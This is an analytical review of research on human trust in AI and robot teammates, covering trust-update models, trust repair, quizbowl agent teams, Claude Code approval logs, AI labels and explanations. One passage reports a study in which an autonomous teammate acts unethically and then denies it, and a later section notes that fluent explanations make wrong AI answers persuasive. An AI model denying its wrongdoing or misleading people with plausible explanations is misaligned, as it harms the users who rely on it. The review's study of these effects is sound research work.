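In the version by Bhat, Shi and colleagues, a recommendation succeeds if following it leaves the person at least as well off, *by that person's own priorities*, as doing the opposite. Suppose the robot recommends protective gear, which takes five minutes to put on, and there is a small fire behind the door that would have caused a light burn. The advice succeeds for a worker who considers a light burn as bad as losing ten minutes, but fails for one who considers it as bad as losing two. With the invented weights above, the first worker's trust rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the second's falls to 0.40. Without information about a person's priorities, a robot can't determine whether its advice raised or lowered their trust, which is one reason to build robots that learn those priorities.

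Shared values can therefore raise trust without any liking or moral approval, because a robot that weighs burns and minutes as the worker does will more often give advice that he counts as successful. But in the model, advice succeeds or fails by its outcome, so a robot with the right priorities can still lose trust. If there is a one in ten chance of fire behind each door, a worker who considers a burn as bad as losing 100 minutes should wear the gear every time. A robot that gives this advice at ten doors will typically waste his time at nine of them. That counts as nine failures and one success, and his trust falls to 0.18. A reckless robot that advises going in without the gear gets nine successes and one failure, and his trust rises to 0.65, even though he would have disagreed with its advice at every door.

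Whether people really judge advice this way has to be tested. A sensible worker would not blame the robot for advising gear when a fire was possible but turned out not to be there, but someone who has lost 45 minutes to unnecessary gear may be less forgiving.

The model also assumes that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise decide for themselves. Patton's average correlation of .15 between trust and reliance makes this assumption hard to accept. The part of the model that predicts trust ratings doesn't need it, so that part can be right even if the part that predicts behaviour is wrong.

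### Three patterns of change

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model on 45 people with an average age of 23. Each played a soldier searching 100 houses in a simulated town. At each house, a drone recommended either going straight in or first sending an armoured robot vehicle, which took about ten seconds. Meeting a gunman without the vehicle took away five points of health. Participants received $20 and could earn up to $10 more by finishing quickly and in good health. After every house, they used a slider to rate their trust in the drone's recommendations. In this version, the researchers judged success by weights they had set for the task instead of by each participant's own priorities.

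The model's predictions were off by about 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhat and colleagues then sorted participants into three groups based on how far the predictions missed for each person and how high that person's trust was overall.

- **Bayesian decision makers** had fairly high trust that rose and fell much as the model predicted.
- **Disbelievers** were also predictable, but their trust stayed low.
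- **Oscillators** changed their ratings so sharply that the model predicted them poorly.

Guo and Yang had already found the same three patterns. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found them again among 130 people working with an automated threat detector. Of these people, 91 were Bayesian decision makers, 25 were disbelievers and 14 were oscillators. All three types appeared however reliable the detector was.

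The grouping method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researcher requests, so three groups don't prove that there are three kinds of people. The groups may be parts of a continuous range. The term "oscillator" also partly describes someone the model fails to predict, so a bored participant who moved the slider at random would be labeled an oscillator. Oscillators did report more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, but that could be true whether their trust really fluctuated or they answered at random.

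Disbelievers matter more to designers of AI teammates, because if about one person in five keeps a low opinion of a machine however well it works, better performance alone won't calibrate everyone's trust. In the 2022 experiment, disbelievers had expected less of automation before they started. They were also less extroverted than oscillators, but the experiment had only 45 people in three groups, so the personality differences should be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on them.

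### Do failures count for more?

Failures tend to change trust more than successes do, which researchers call "negativity bias". *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* lists it as one of three key properties of how trust changes. The model allows for this bias, since v_f can be larger than v_s, but doesn't require it.

Failures can look more powerful even to someone who weighs both equally. To bring expected trust back to where it was before a failure, the machine needs this many successes:

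(v_f ÷ v_s) × (α ÷ β)

If the two weights are equal and trust is 0.5, one success undoes one failure. If trust is 0.9, α is nine times β, so it takes nine successes to undo one failure. This is fair, because someone who expects a machine to be right nine times in ten learns much more from a wrong answer than from another correct one.

When people already trust the machine, their trust will drop more on average after a failure than it rises after a success, even if they weigh the two equally. That difference therefore isn't evidence of negativity bias. To test for the bias, an experimenter has to compare the estimated weights people give to successes and failures, or look at people whose trust was near the middle of the scale beforehand. The distinction matters in practice because someone who weighs both equally will eventually reach calibrated trust, while someone who weighs failures more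 heavily won't.

The model also counts failures without regard to their severity or order, which may not be how people respond. In the model, a robot that sends a worker into a fire loses no more trust than one that wastes five minutes, and a failure in the first building has the same effect by the end as one in the fifth. Bailey found another asymmetry, this one in social behaviour. An AI teammate that adapted to people's social expectations could benefit trust, but one that misjudged them harmed it more.

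### Can an AI repair trust after a failure?

In the Beta model, only more successes can repair trust, because an apology changes neither α nor β. People often expect words to help, though, and experimenters have tested whether they do.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained what had happened or promised to do better. None of the four fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes, and denial was the least effective.

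In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble and colleagues (2022) studied ethical breaches instead of errors. Forty teams of two people and an autonomous teammate carried out three missions. In each mission, the autonomous teammate acted ethically or unethically and then apologised or issued a denial. Unethical behaviour lowered people's trust in the teammate and in the team as a whole, and neither an apology nor a denial restored it. With 40 teams, the study could have missed a small benefit from apologising.

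Unethical behaviour lowered trust in that experiment without lowering the teams' scores, so people were responding to something the score didn't measure. This fits the distinction that Mayer and colleagues draw between ability and integrity. A skilled colleague can make a mistake and still be skilled, but someone who knowingly does wrong has revealed something about their principles, which an apology doesn't undo. A model that defined success by the mission score alone would leave out the breach, but the breach could at least count as a failure if success included everything the person cares about.

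Repairing trust is desirable only if the machine is trustworthy. Suppose a robot apologises for missing a fire because heat has damaged its sensor. If the apology works perfectly, the worker will trust the broken sensor as much as he trusted it when it worked. If engineers replace the sensor, he has good reason to disregard the old failures, but the Beta model would keep counting them indefinitely. Evidence that the fault has been fixed should help people calibrate their trust more than any apology would.

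### When experienced players hand over a decision

In the experiments above, researchers chose the AI and participants had little at stake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who could choose their AI teammates and wanted to win. They ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia contest, with 23 experienced players in nine teams and 16 AI agents. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent, and they used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind current ones. Players knew the agents only by nickname and had to learn from experience which were good.

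Teams learned quite well which agents performed well. They picked agents before each round or game, and in the in-person tournament their pick order largely matched the agents' performance (a rank correlation of .76 with points scored). The online correlation was .57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents.

The game involved two kinds of reliance. The first was letting an AI agent act without review. Players and agents raced to answer a question as a moderator read it out, and a wrong answer before the end lost the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it, as the Beta model would suggest. But a single failure could also be enough to make a team want an agent muted. One agent answered "Willy Wonka", with 90 per cent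 confidence, to a question about Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A model that only counts failures would give that answer the same weight as any other mistake.

Muted agents still gave suggestions in the second part of the game, so a team could reject an agent's judgement about when to speak but use its knowledge. Lee and See would call this selective trust "specificity".

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. They also compared the timing of each muting with the best moment, chosen with full knowledge of what the agent would do next. By that standard, 73 per cent of mutings came too late, 18 per cent too early and 9 per cent on time. Late muting is to be expected, since a team has to see an agent fail before it has a reason to mute it. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too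 soon on average, which suggests that some teams gave up on an agent after a brief bad spell. The paper also reports an average of 3.4 questions too early across all mutings, but this is inconsistent with the other figures. Even if every late muting had been only just late, the average would be 1.8 questions too early.

In the second part, teams gave their own answer, saw answers from two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for a randomly chosen agent and 81.7 per cent for the teams' final answers. Someone who always knew which agent to believe would have scored only 77.6 per cent.

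Gor and colleagues report low rates of misplaced reliance, defined roughly as the reverse of the two ratios by Schemmer and colleagues:

- **Under-reliance** was 3.9 per cent. It covers cases where the team was wrong at first and the right answer appeared somewhere in at least one agent's output, including its explanation. The rate is the share in which the team kept its first answer.
- **Over-reliance** was 1.7 per cent. It covers cases where the team was right at first and at least one agent was wrong. The rate is the share in which the team switched.

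Neither rate includes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another. This omission matters because teams often didn't know the answer and had to decide which agent to believe. When they didn't know and one agent had the right answer, they chose that agent 83.3 per cent of the time.

The counts behind the rates are also inconsistent. The paper gives 998 cases for under-reliance and 666 for over-reliance. No case can belong to both, because a team's first answer is either wrong or right, yet the two counts add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the tournaments. The rates are probably low whichever counts are correct, but their exact values are doubtful.

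Under-reliance rose to 64.5 per cent (20 errors in 31 cases) when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Those 20 errors make up about half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments.

But keeping an answer that an agent supports may be a good policy. If the paper's counts are roughly right, there were at least 183 cases where the team was right, one agent agreed and the other didn't. A team that always kept its answer when exactly one agent backed it would have been right in at least 183 of 214 cases, or 86 per cent. So some of the 31 failures that look like bias are errors that come from following a rule that usually works.

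With practice, teams got better at picking the right agent when the agents disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27.1 per cent to 75.0 per cent over the rounds. This improvement is harder to explain as a general rise in trust, because trusting AI more would not by itself have helped teams decide which agent to follow.

### What logs of coding agents record

Tournaments last a few hours, but developers of AI agents have records that cover months, especially for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used that option.

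The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. These trends are compatible because someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while someone who has turned approval off has to watch and step in. Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervise the agent more than how much they supervise it.

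Anthropic also found that among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more as it improved, or because it made fewer mistakes for them to correct.

Anthropic calls the gradual rise in automatic approval a sign of growing trust, but offers another explanation in a passage reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026). The default was to approve each action by hand, so users may simply have changed the setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. Disappointed users also probably stopped long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists largely of people who liked the agent. This selection effect could make average approval rise with experience even if no individual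 changed their mind.

Manual approval is not a clear sign of distrust either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, and many were probably clicking without reading, but they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is worth reading because a bad one can waste an afternoon, whereas the hundredth request to run a routine command is mostly an interruption. Someone who turns off those requests may be tired of them without trusting the agent any more than before.

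Independent data show that people keep supervising coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with these agents, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Even people who left all the coding to the agent often objected to what it produced.

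How much freedom people give an agent also depends heavily on who they are. Developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) rated how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task. Just over half gave agents a lot of autonomy for testing, and about a third did for planning. Differences between developers explained much more of the variation than differences between tasks, though the two together explained just under 30 per cent. The rest may include measurement error and each person's particular habits. The survey doesn't show whether the cautious developers had worse experiences or would, like the disbelievers, have been cautious anyway.

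Later logs will be even harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check approves or blocks most actions without asking the user. An agent may now act without a user's approval because the user has never opened the settings, or because the user decided to allow it after 750 sessions. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know who chose the setting and ask them why.

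## Do people trust an AI teammate as they trust a human one?

To test whether people trust an AI less than they would trust a person in the same role, researchers need an experiment in which some people work with an AI and others work with a human who behaves the same way. The coding logs don't allow this comparison because no human was doing the agent's job.

### One teammate, two labels

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, ran two such experiments, mainly with university students. In the first, 247 pairs planned a fitness app by typing messages to each other. One person played the designer and the other the software developer, and each had information the other needed. In about half the pairs, the instructions said the developer was an AI, although a student always played that role. All the developers practised the same rules for writing like a chatbot,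 such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so the two kinds of pair differed mainly in whether the developer was labelled an AI.

The designers then rated their partners. Cognitive trust is based on judging someone to be competent and reliable, and affective trust is based on feeling close to them. The last column gives each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published means.

| Designer's side of the pair | "AI" partner | Human partner | Gap |
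|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 0.36 |
| Affective trust (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.51 | 0.11 |
| Trust in the team (1–5) | 3.80 | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| Identification with the team | 4.66 | 5.23 | 0.33 |
| Team's score on the task | 13.82 | 13.91 | 0.06 |

Only the gaps in cognitive trust and identification were statistically significant. The gap in team trust fell just short of significance (p = .061), but the paper's table of correlations shows significantly lower team trust with an "AI" partner, so we can't rule out an effect of the label. Students played both kinds of developer and the teams performed equally well, so participants had no obvious reason to trust the "AI" partners less.

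Georganta and Ulfert had predicted that the AI label would reduce trust by making the partner seem less trustworthy (in ability, integrity and benevolence) and less similar. In their statistical model, the label lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 points, and each additional point of trustworthiness went with 0.69 more points of trust. Lower perceived trustworthiness therefore accounted for 0.13 points (0.19 × 0.69) of the 0.25-point fall in trust, or about half. Similarity accounted for only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance.

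That explanation is less certain than the fall in trust itself. The paper's text gives −0.04 as the upper end of the interval around the −0.13, but a table gives −0.004, which would mean the interval barely excludes zero. The paper also reports a correlation of .01 between the label and perceived trustworthiness, whereas the model implies about −.14.

The students who played the AI trusted their partners less than the other developers did (3.57 against 3.85). They knew their partners were human, so suspicion of machines can't explain the difference. Perhaps the designers wrote more coldly to an "AI" and the developers noticed, or perhaps pretending to be a machine made the developers feel less like members of a team.

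The second experiment added a marketing expert to each team and included 106 teams of three. This time the designers and marketing experts reported almost the same cognitive trust in the developer whether it was labeled an AI (3.93) or a human (3.95), and the AI label didn't lower trust in the team. Georganta and Ulfert suggest introducing AI into teams that already have at least two humans.

The evidence for that advice is weak. People were not randomly assigned to pairs or threes, and the second experiment had fewer than half as many teams as the first. By a rough calculation, an experiment of that size would detect a gap as large as the one in the pairs only about half the time. The difference between the two experiments' results is also small enough to be due to chance.

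### What "similar" meant

In both kinds of three-member team, people who saw their teammates as more trustworthy or more similar at the start trusted them more later, and people who trusted their teammates more also trusted the team more. The effects were small. A one-point difference in perceived trustworthiness was associated with a 0.07-point difference in team trust through trust in teammates, and a one-point difference in perceived similarity with a 0.08-point difference.

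Georganta and Ulfert measured similarity by asking people how far they agreed with five statements, including one about being alike in "outlook, perspective, and values" and another about seeing things in much the same way. The experimenters gave the "AI" no particular values and never asked participants about their own priorities. Members of the three-person teams first rated similarity after exchanging only short introductions about their roles. The score therefore reflects an impression of being alike. Value similarity is narrower. It is how closely the priorities an AI expresses match a given person's, and experimenters can vary it directly.

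Ratings of similarity and trustworthiness also correlated at .82 in the teams of three, so both may largely reflect one good or bad first impression. In the human-AI teams, half the ratings in the averages were about the other human. Georganta and Ulfert recommend making AI teammates seem more similar to the people they work with, but they didn't vary similarity, so their results can't show that this would work.

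### Trust at the level of the team

In a rescue crew of two humans and a robot, each human can trust the robot, the other human and the crew as a whole. These six attitudes can differ. For example, one human may trust the other without being trusted back. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), researchers typically measure "team trust" by asking whether humans trust the agents, which covers only two of the six.

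Georganta and Ulfert asked about trust in the whole team, using eight items that Jarvenpaa and Leidner had developed for people working together online. One item concerns whether team members are considerate of one another's feelings. Agreement with that item is hard to interpret when one member is a program.

A team's average trust rating can also hide disagreement. Suppose two workers in one crew both rate their trust in a robot at 4 out of 7, while in another crew one worker rates it 7 and the other 1. Both crews average 4, but in the second, one worker enters rooms relying on the robot's report while the other searches every room again. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush argue in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers should measure this spread as well as the average.

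Teammates may give similar ratings without sharing a state of trust as a team. In the teams of three, teammates' ratings of team trust were much closer than random answers would have been (an agreement index of .88, where 1 is perfect). But ratings from two people on the same team were hardly more alike than ratings from two people on different teams (an intraclass correlation of .11, which was not statistically significant). Both results can occur when nearly everyone gives high ratings, and the average here was 4.25 out of 5. Averages of such ratings may reflect how content participants were in general more than anything particular to their teams.

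Chung and colleagues had 30 teams, each with two humans and two agents, move coloured blocks to a drop zone. Each agent was either fully reliable or right half the time. Members of teams that finished faster trusted their team more and agreed more closely in their trust ratings. But reliable agents would both speed up the work and raise trust, so the association doesn't show that agreement made teams faster.

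Researchers have more recently studied how trust in individual members combines into trust in the team. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) aimed to validate a scale and to model team trust from trust in each agent. *From Parts to Whole* (2025) examined how trust in AI and trust in humans affect trust in a system that contains both.

How much a worker should trust a team as a whole depends on how its members divide the work, so no single formula is right for every team. Suppose a worker correctly expects a robot to be right 70 per cent of the time and a human colleague 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. If the job goes well only when both are right, the team succeeds 63 per cent of the time. If either can catch a danger that the other misses, it succeeds 97 per cent of the time. A worker who averaged his trust in the two members would expect 80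 per cent in both cases. He would overtrust the first team and undertrust the second, even though his trust in each member was calibrated.

Trust in one agent can also affect trust in another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study by Chung and Yang in which people judged one agent in the presence of another. Some people's opinion of one agent pulled their opinion of the other towards it, a smaller group exaggerated the difference between the two, and others did neither. A crew with one faulty robot may therefore stop trusting a good one too. That makes sense if the robots share a sensor or a manufacturer, but otherwise the crew loses the benefit of a working robot.

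### How trust passes from one person to another

People also form opinions of machines they have never used, from colleagues who have. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model from the previous section so that a colleague's opinion can also add to the running totals of good experiences (α) and bad ones (β):

α rises by w_s × c × (r − t) if r is greater than t

β rises by w_f × c × (t − r) if r is less than t

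Here *t* is the person's own trust in the machine, *r* is the trust a colleague reports, and *c* is the person's trust in that colleague. The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly the person responds to good and bad reports.

Suppose a worker's α and β are both 10, so his trust in the machine is 0.50. A colleague reports trust of 0.80 in it, and w_s is 10 (an invented value). If the worker trusts the colleague at 0.9, α rises by 2.7 and his trust in the machine rises to 0.56. If he trusts the colleague at only 0.3, his trust in the machine rises to 0.52.

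In the model, a colleague's report has no effect if it matches the trust the worker already has. This is odd because if ten colleagues had each tried the robot and independently reached the worker's opinion, he should hold that opinion more firmly, and the robot's next failure should change it less.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people looking for threats with two drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone and rated it, then learned their partner's rating of the other drone and rated that one too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.044 for the better drone and 0.069 for the worse one. A model that ignored the partner's reports had average errors of 0.075 and 0.095.

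The new model was almost bound to do better, though, because it contains the simpler model as a special case and has two extra adjustable weights for each person, and Guo and colleagues measured its errors on the same ratings they had used to set those weights. A fairer test would set the weights using the early sessions and predict the ratings in the later ones. People also had no other new information about the partner's drone, so the experiment can't show how much they would rely on a report compared with their own evidence.

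Later studies cover how trust spreads between teammates. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compares friends with strangers, and *Trust Contagion in Team of Teams (ToT) for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) looks at several connected teams. Passing trust on can help or harm a team. A report from someone who has used a robot in 50 buildings can save a newcomer many mistakes, but a persuasive colleague who has misjudged the robot will spread the error.

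### When an AI corrects a human expert

Many people who depend on an AI never use it themselves. For example, a patient may see software correct her doctor without being able to tell whether either is right. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) put 157 online participants in a similar position. Through a series of screenshots and messages, each played a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser.

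In some versions, the student chose a course that the rules didn't allow, and the adviser missed it. Then the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book, an AI found it when the adviser asked for help, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it without being asked. In other versions, nothing went wrong. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants trusted an adviser who missed the mistake much less than one who made no error. When there was no AI, they rated the first at 64 out of 100 for trustworthiness and the second at 85. Their trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the versions where it corrected a mistake and those where it had nothing to correct. Trust in the adviser and AI as a pair fell slightly when the adviser made the error. Where an AI was present, the error accounted for 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of the adviser, but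 only 3 to 6 per cent in ratings of the pair, and one of the three ratings of the pair did not fall significantly.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows people both that the process can recover from errors and that the adviser needed correcting. They think people hold the human they deal with responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and didn't ask about responsibility. They also point out that participants had little to judge the AI by, because they never saw it fail or learned how it had spotted the mistake.

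Expectations could produce the same asymmetry even if people treat humans and machines alike. A student presumably expects both an adviser and a course-checking program to know the rules, so a correct catch is no surprise but a miss is. In the Beta model, too, a failure lowers high trust much more than a success raises it. The AI was always right in this experiment, so testing whether people are harder on the human would require a version in which the AI makes the mistake and the adviser corrects it.

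The AI may have reduced how much an error put people off the adviser. Participants rated their willingness to use the adviser again from 1 to 7. An error lowered that rating by 2.0 points when there was no AI, by 1.2 when the adviser called on one, and by 0.6 when the AI stepped in by itself. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so a bigger study would be worthwhile.

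Chung and Yang's *"Should I Rely on You or the AI?"* (2026) seems to point the other way. According to Purdue University's summary, people leading mixed teams kept a stable level of trust in their human members but lost trust in AI agents with low ability, and lost more in agents with low integrity. The leaders gave humans a basic level of trust because humans can adapt, and judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. This would show leniency towards humans only if the human members had failed in the same ways as the agents. Kim and colleagues show that a human's visible error can also reduce trust.

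### Labels and human-like manners

These results don't show that people always trust an AI less than a human. Georganta and Ulfert cite earlier studies with opposite results. People who imagined a medical examination trusted an AI less than a human, but people have sometimes trusted an AI more when it had special expertise. Labeling a teammate as an AI presumably affects trust by making people think of what they expect from an AI on that particular task.

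Those expectations may also have changed. Georganta and Ulfert used students to play the AI because AI couldn't hold a natural conversation at the time, and they note that most participants had never worked with an AI teammate. Participants were told only that their partner was an AI, so some may have imagined a customer-service bot and others something much more capable. Someone who now uses a language model every day knows better what it can do and what it gets wrong, so being told that a partner is an AI could raise or lower their trust.

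The experiments provide little evidence about human-like design. The "AI" had no face or voice, and developers under both labels practised writing in the same flat style. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out the warmth and small talk a human colleague would normally bring, so the full difference in trust between a human and a machine might be larger. Separating the effect of the label from that of warmth would take four groups, with a warm or a flat partner under a human or an AI label. The partner's reliability would matter too, as it did in Bailey's experiments.

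Language models make the comparison easier to run, because one model can play the partner in all four groups. The quizbowl tournaments by Gor and colleagues used real language models, but the players knew that the agents were AI, so we can't tell from them whether a human with the same record would have earned more trust. Kim and colleagues showed participants only prepared messages from their AI, so they didn't test a working model.

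### Did lower trust harm the teams?

The label had no measurable effect on how well the teams did. Scores differed by 0.09 points for pairs and 0.02 points for groups of three (16.91 against 16.93), and neither difference was close to statistical significance.

In the pairs, however, even a real effect of lower trust on the score would have been very hard to detect. Cognitive trust correlated with the team's score at .18. If that correlation were entirely causal, a fall in trust of 0.36 standard deviations would lower the score by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.18), or roughly 0.09 points. The observed gap was the same size, but a gap that small could just as well be due to chance.

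Distrust also had little opportunity to do harm in this design, because the designer and the developer had to discuss every feature together. At work, someone who doubts an AI teammate can stop consulting it. Georganta and Ulfert also excluded teams that exchanged too few messages, 18 pairs in the first experiment and 11 teams of three in the second. That was reasonable in a study of teamwork, but if distrust makes people stop talking to a teammate, it may have harmed the excluded teams most.

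## Does explaining its reasoning or values make an AI more trusted?

If a worker has stopped consulting a robot because he doubts it, its designers might try to regain his trust by having it explain itself. At the fourth building, it could disclose its plan (go in without protective gear), its reasons (the scan found no gas), its uncertainty (a one in ten chance of fire) or its priorities (how many lost minutes it counts as equal to a burn). Most of the experiments below deal with plans, reasons and uncertainty, and very few with priorities.

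### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a machine should show its operator. The model adapts Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people perceive their surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next. The table applies the model's three levels to an invented message from the robot.

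| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals and proposed action | Scan of building 4 finished. Go in without gear. |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | No gas found. One warm spot on the stairs. Gear takes five minutes to put on. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | The search should take eight minutes. Chance of fire: one in ten. |

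An operator doesn't always need all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* presents a later version of the model that adds transparency from the human to the machine, since a machine that works as a teammate also needs information about the human.

Chen and colleagues thought a good display should raise an operator's trust in reliable machines and lower it in unreliable ones, so they did not expect transparency to raise trust in general. They did expect more information to mean more work for the operator, who has to read it.

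The model has no separate level for priorities. Level 1 includes the machine's goals, but the worker can't tell from a goal such as "search the building safely" how much delay the robot would accept to avoid a burn. He doesn't need to know this if the robot reports the chance of fire and the time the gear takes, because he can then weigh one against the other by his own priorities.

The robot's priorities matter more if it gives only its recommendation. Suppose it treats a burn as equal to 30 lost minutes, and using the gear takes five minutes. If it advises a worker to go in without gear, it must put the chance of fire below one in six (5 ÷ 30). A worker who considers a burn as bad as losing 100 minutes wants the gear whenever the chance is above one in 20, so this advice shouldn't reassure him. He can work that out only if he knows the robot's priorities.

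### What people do with a fuller display

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, students saw roughly level 1, including how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel use and avoiding detection. For the other half, they also saw levels 2 and 3, with bar graphs showing how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

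With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, an improvement of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also decided faster, found the work slightly easier and reported more trust. Trust rose by only about a third of a standard deviation, even in the group where the rise was clearest. Contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected, workload fell, probably because the graphs did arithmetic that students would otherwise have done themselves.

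However, students did not reject more of the *wrong* recommendations, even though the fuller display contained the evidence against them. For example, if the program had overlooked the rain, its graph had no rain symbol. Students told good advice from bad more accurately overall, but only because they accepted more of the good advice. Still, a visible mistake wasn't always a reason to reject a recommendation, because the researchers had added harmless mistakes to some correct recommendations.

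The experiment can't show the effect of disclosing priorities, because the experimenters set the importance of speed, fuel and concealment for each mission, and students saw those weights whichever display they had.

Other experiments with similar tasks suggest that people check a machine's reasoning mainly when they already have doubts. Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that displaying more information helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. They suspected that people with the more reliable program didn't look closely enough at the extra information. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

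There is also some evidence from experts. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual components, such as controllers. The paper draws that conclusion only for component-level automation, not for the third experiment, in which automation took over whole operating procedures.

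In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still help in some settings, but designers can't assume that it will.

### How much do explanations raise stated trust?

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about .20 between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the paper's own scale.

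The results also varied between studies. A rough calculation from their published spread puts the true correlation between about 0 and .4, depending on the setting. A third of the studies measured trust through interviews or observation, which don't readily yield a correlation, so even the average needs some caution.

Individual experiments also show modest rises. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) measured trust with Körber's questionnaire before and after adding explanations to a system that searches for good settings in an optimisation task. When the explanations took the form of rules, the total score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. But people's ratings of their familiarity with such systems also rose, from 2.0 to 2.4 out of 5, as did their general readiness to trust automation. Explaining one system shouldn't change either much, so part of the rise in the total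 score may come from people getting used to the system.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. Trust ratings rose by 0.26 points when the charts came with text, and nearly all of that increase was associated with an increase in how well people felt they understood the AI. The same people gave both ratings, so common-method bias may account for part of that link. A fluent explanation can also make people feel they understand an AI even if the explanation is wrong.

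### Why explanations make wrong answers persuasive

A person who reads a plausible explanation can either check it, which takes effort, or treat it as a sign that the AI is competent. Trusting it unchecked is tempting but doesn't protect against wrong answers, because an AI can usually produce an explanation for those too.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

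Earlier studies had found that explanations improved results, but only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the team. This can happen even if explanations don't help anyone judge an answer. Suppose explanations lead people to accept an extra ten in every 100 of the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, people gain eight right answers and lose two, so their score rises by six points. If it is right half the time, their score doesn't change, and if it is right only 30 per cent of the time, they lose four points. With an AI that is usually right, explanations that only make people accept more answers will look useful, though people would do better still by accepting every answer.

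*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives enough figures to separate how often people agreed with an AI from how well they judged its answers. The researchers showed people answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

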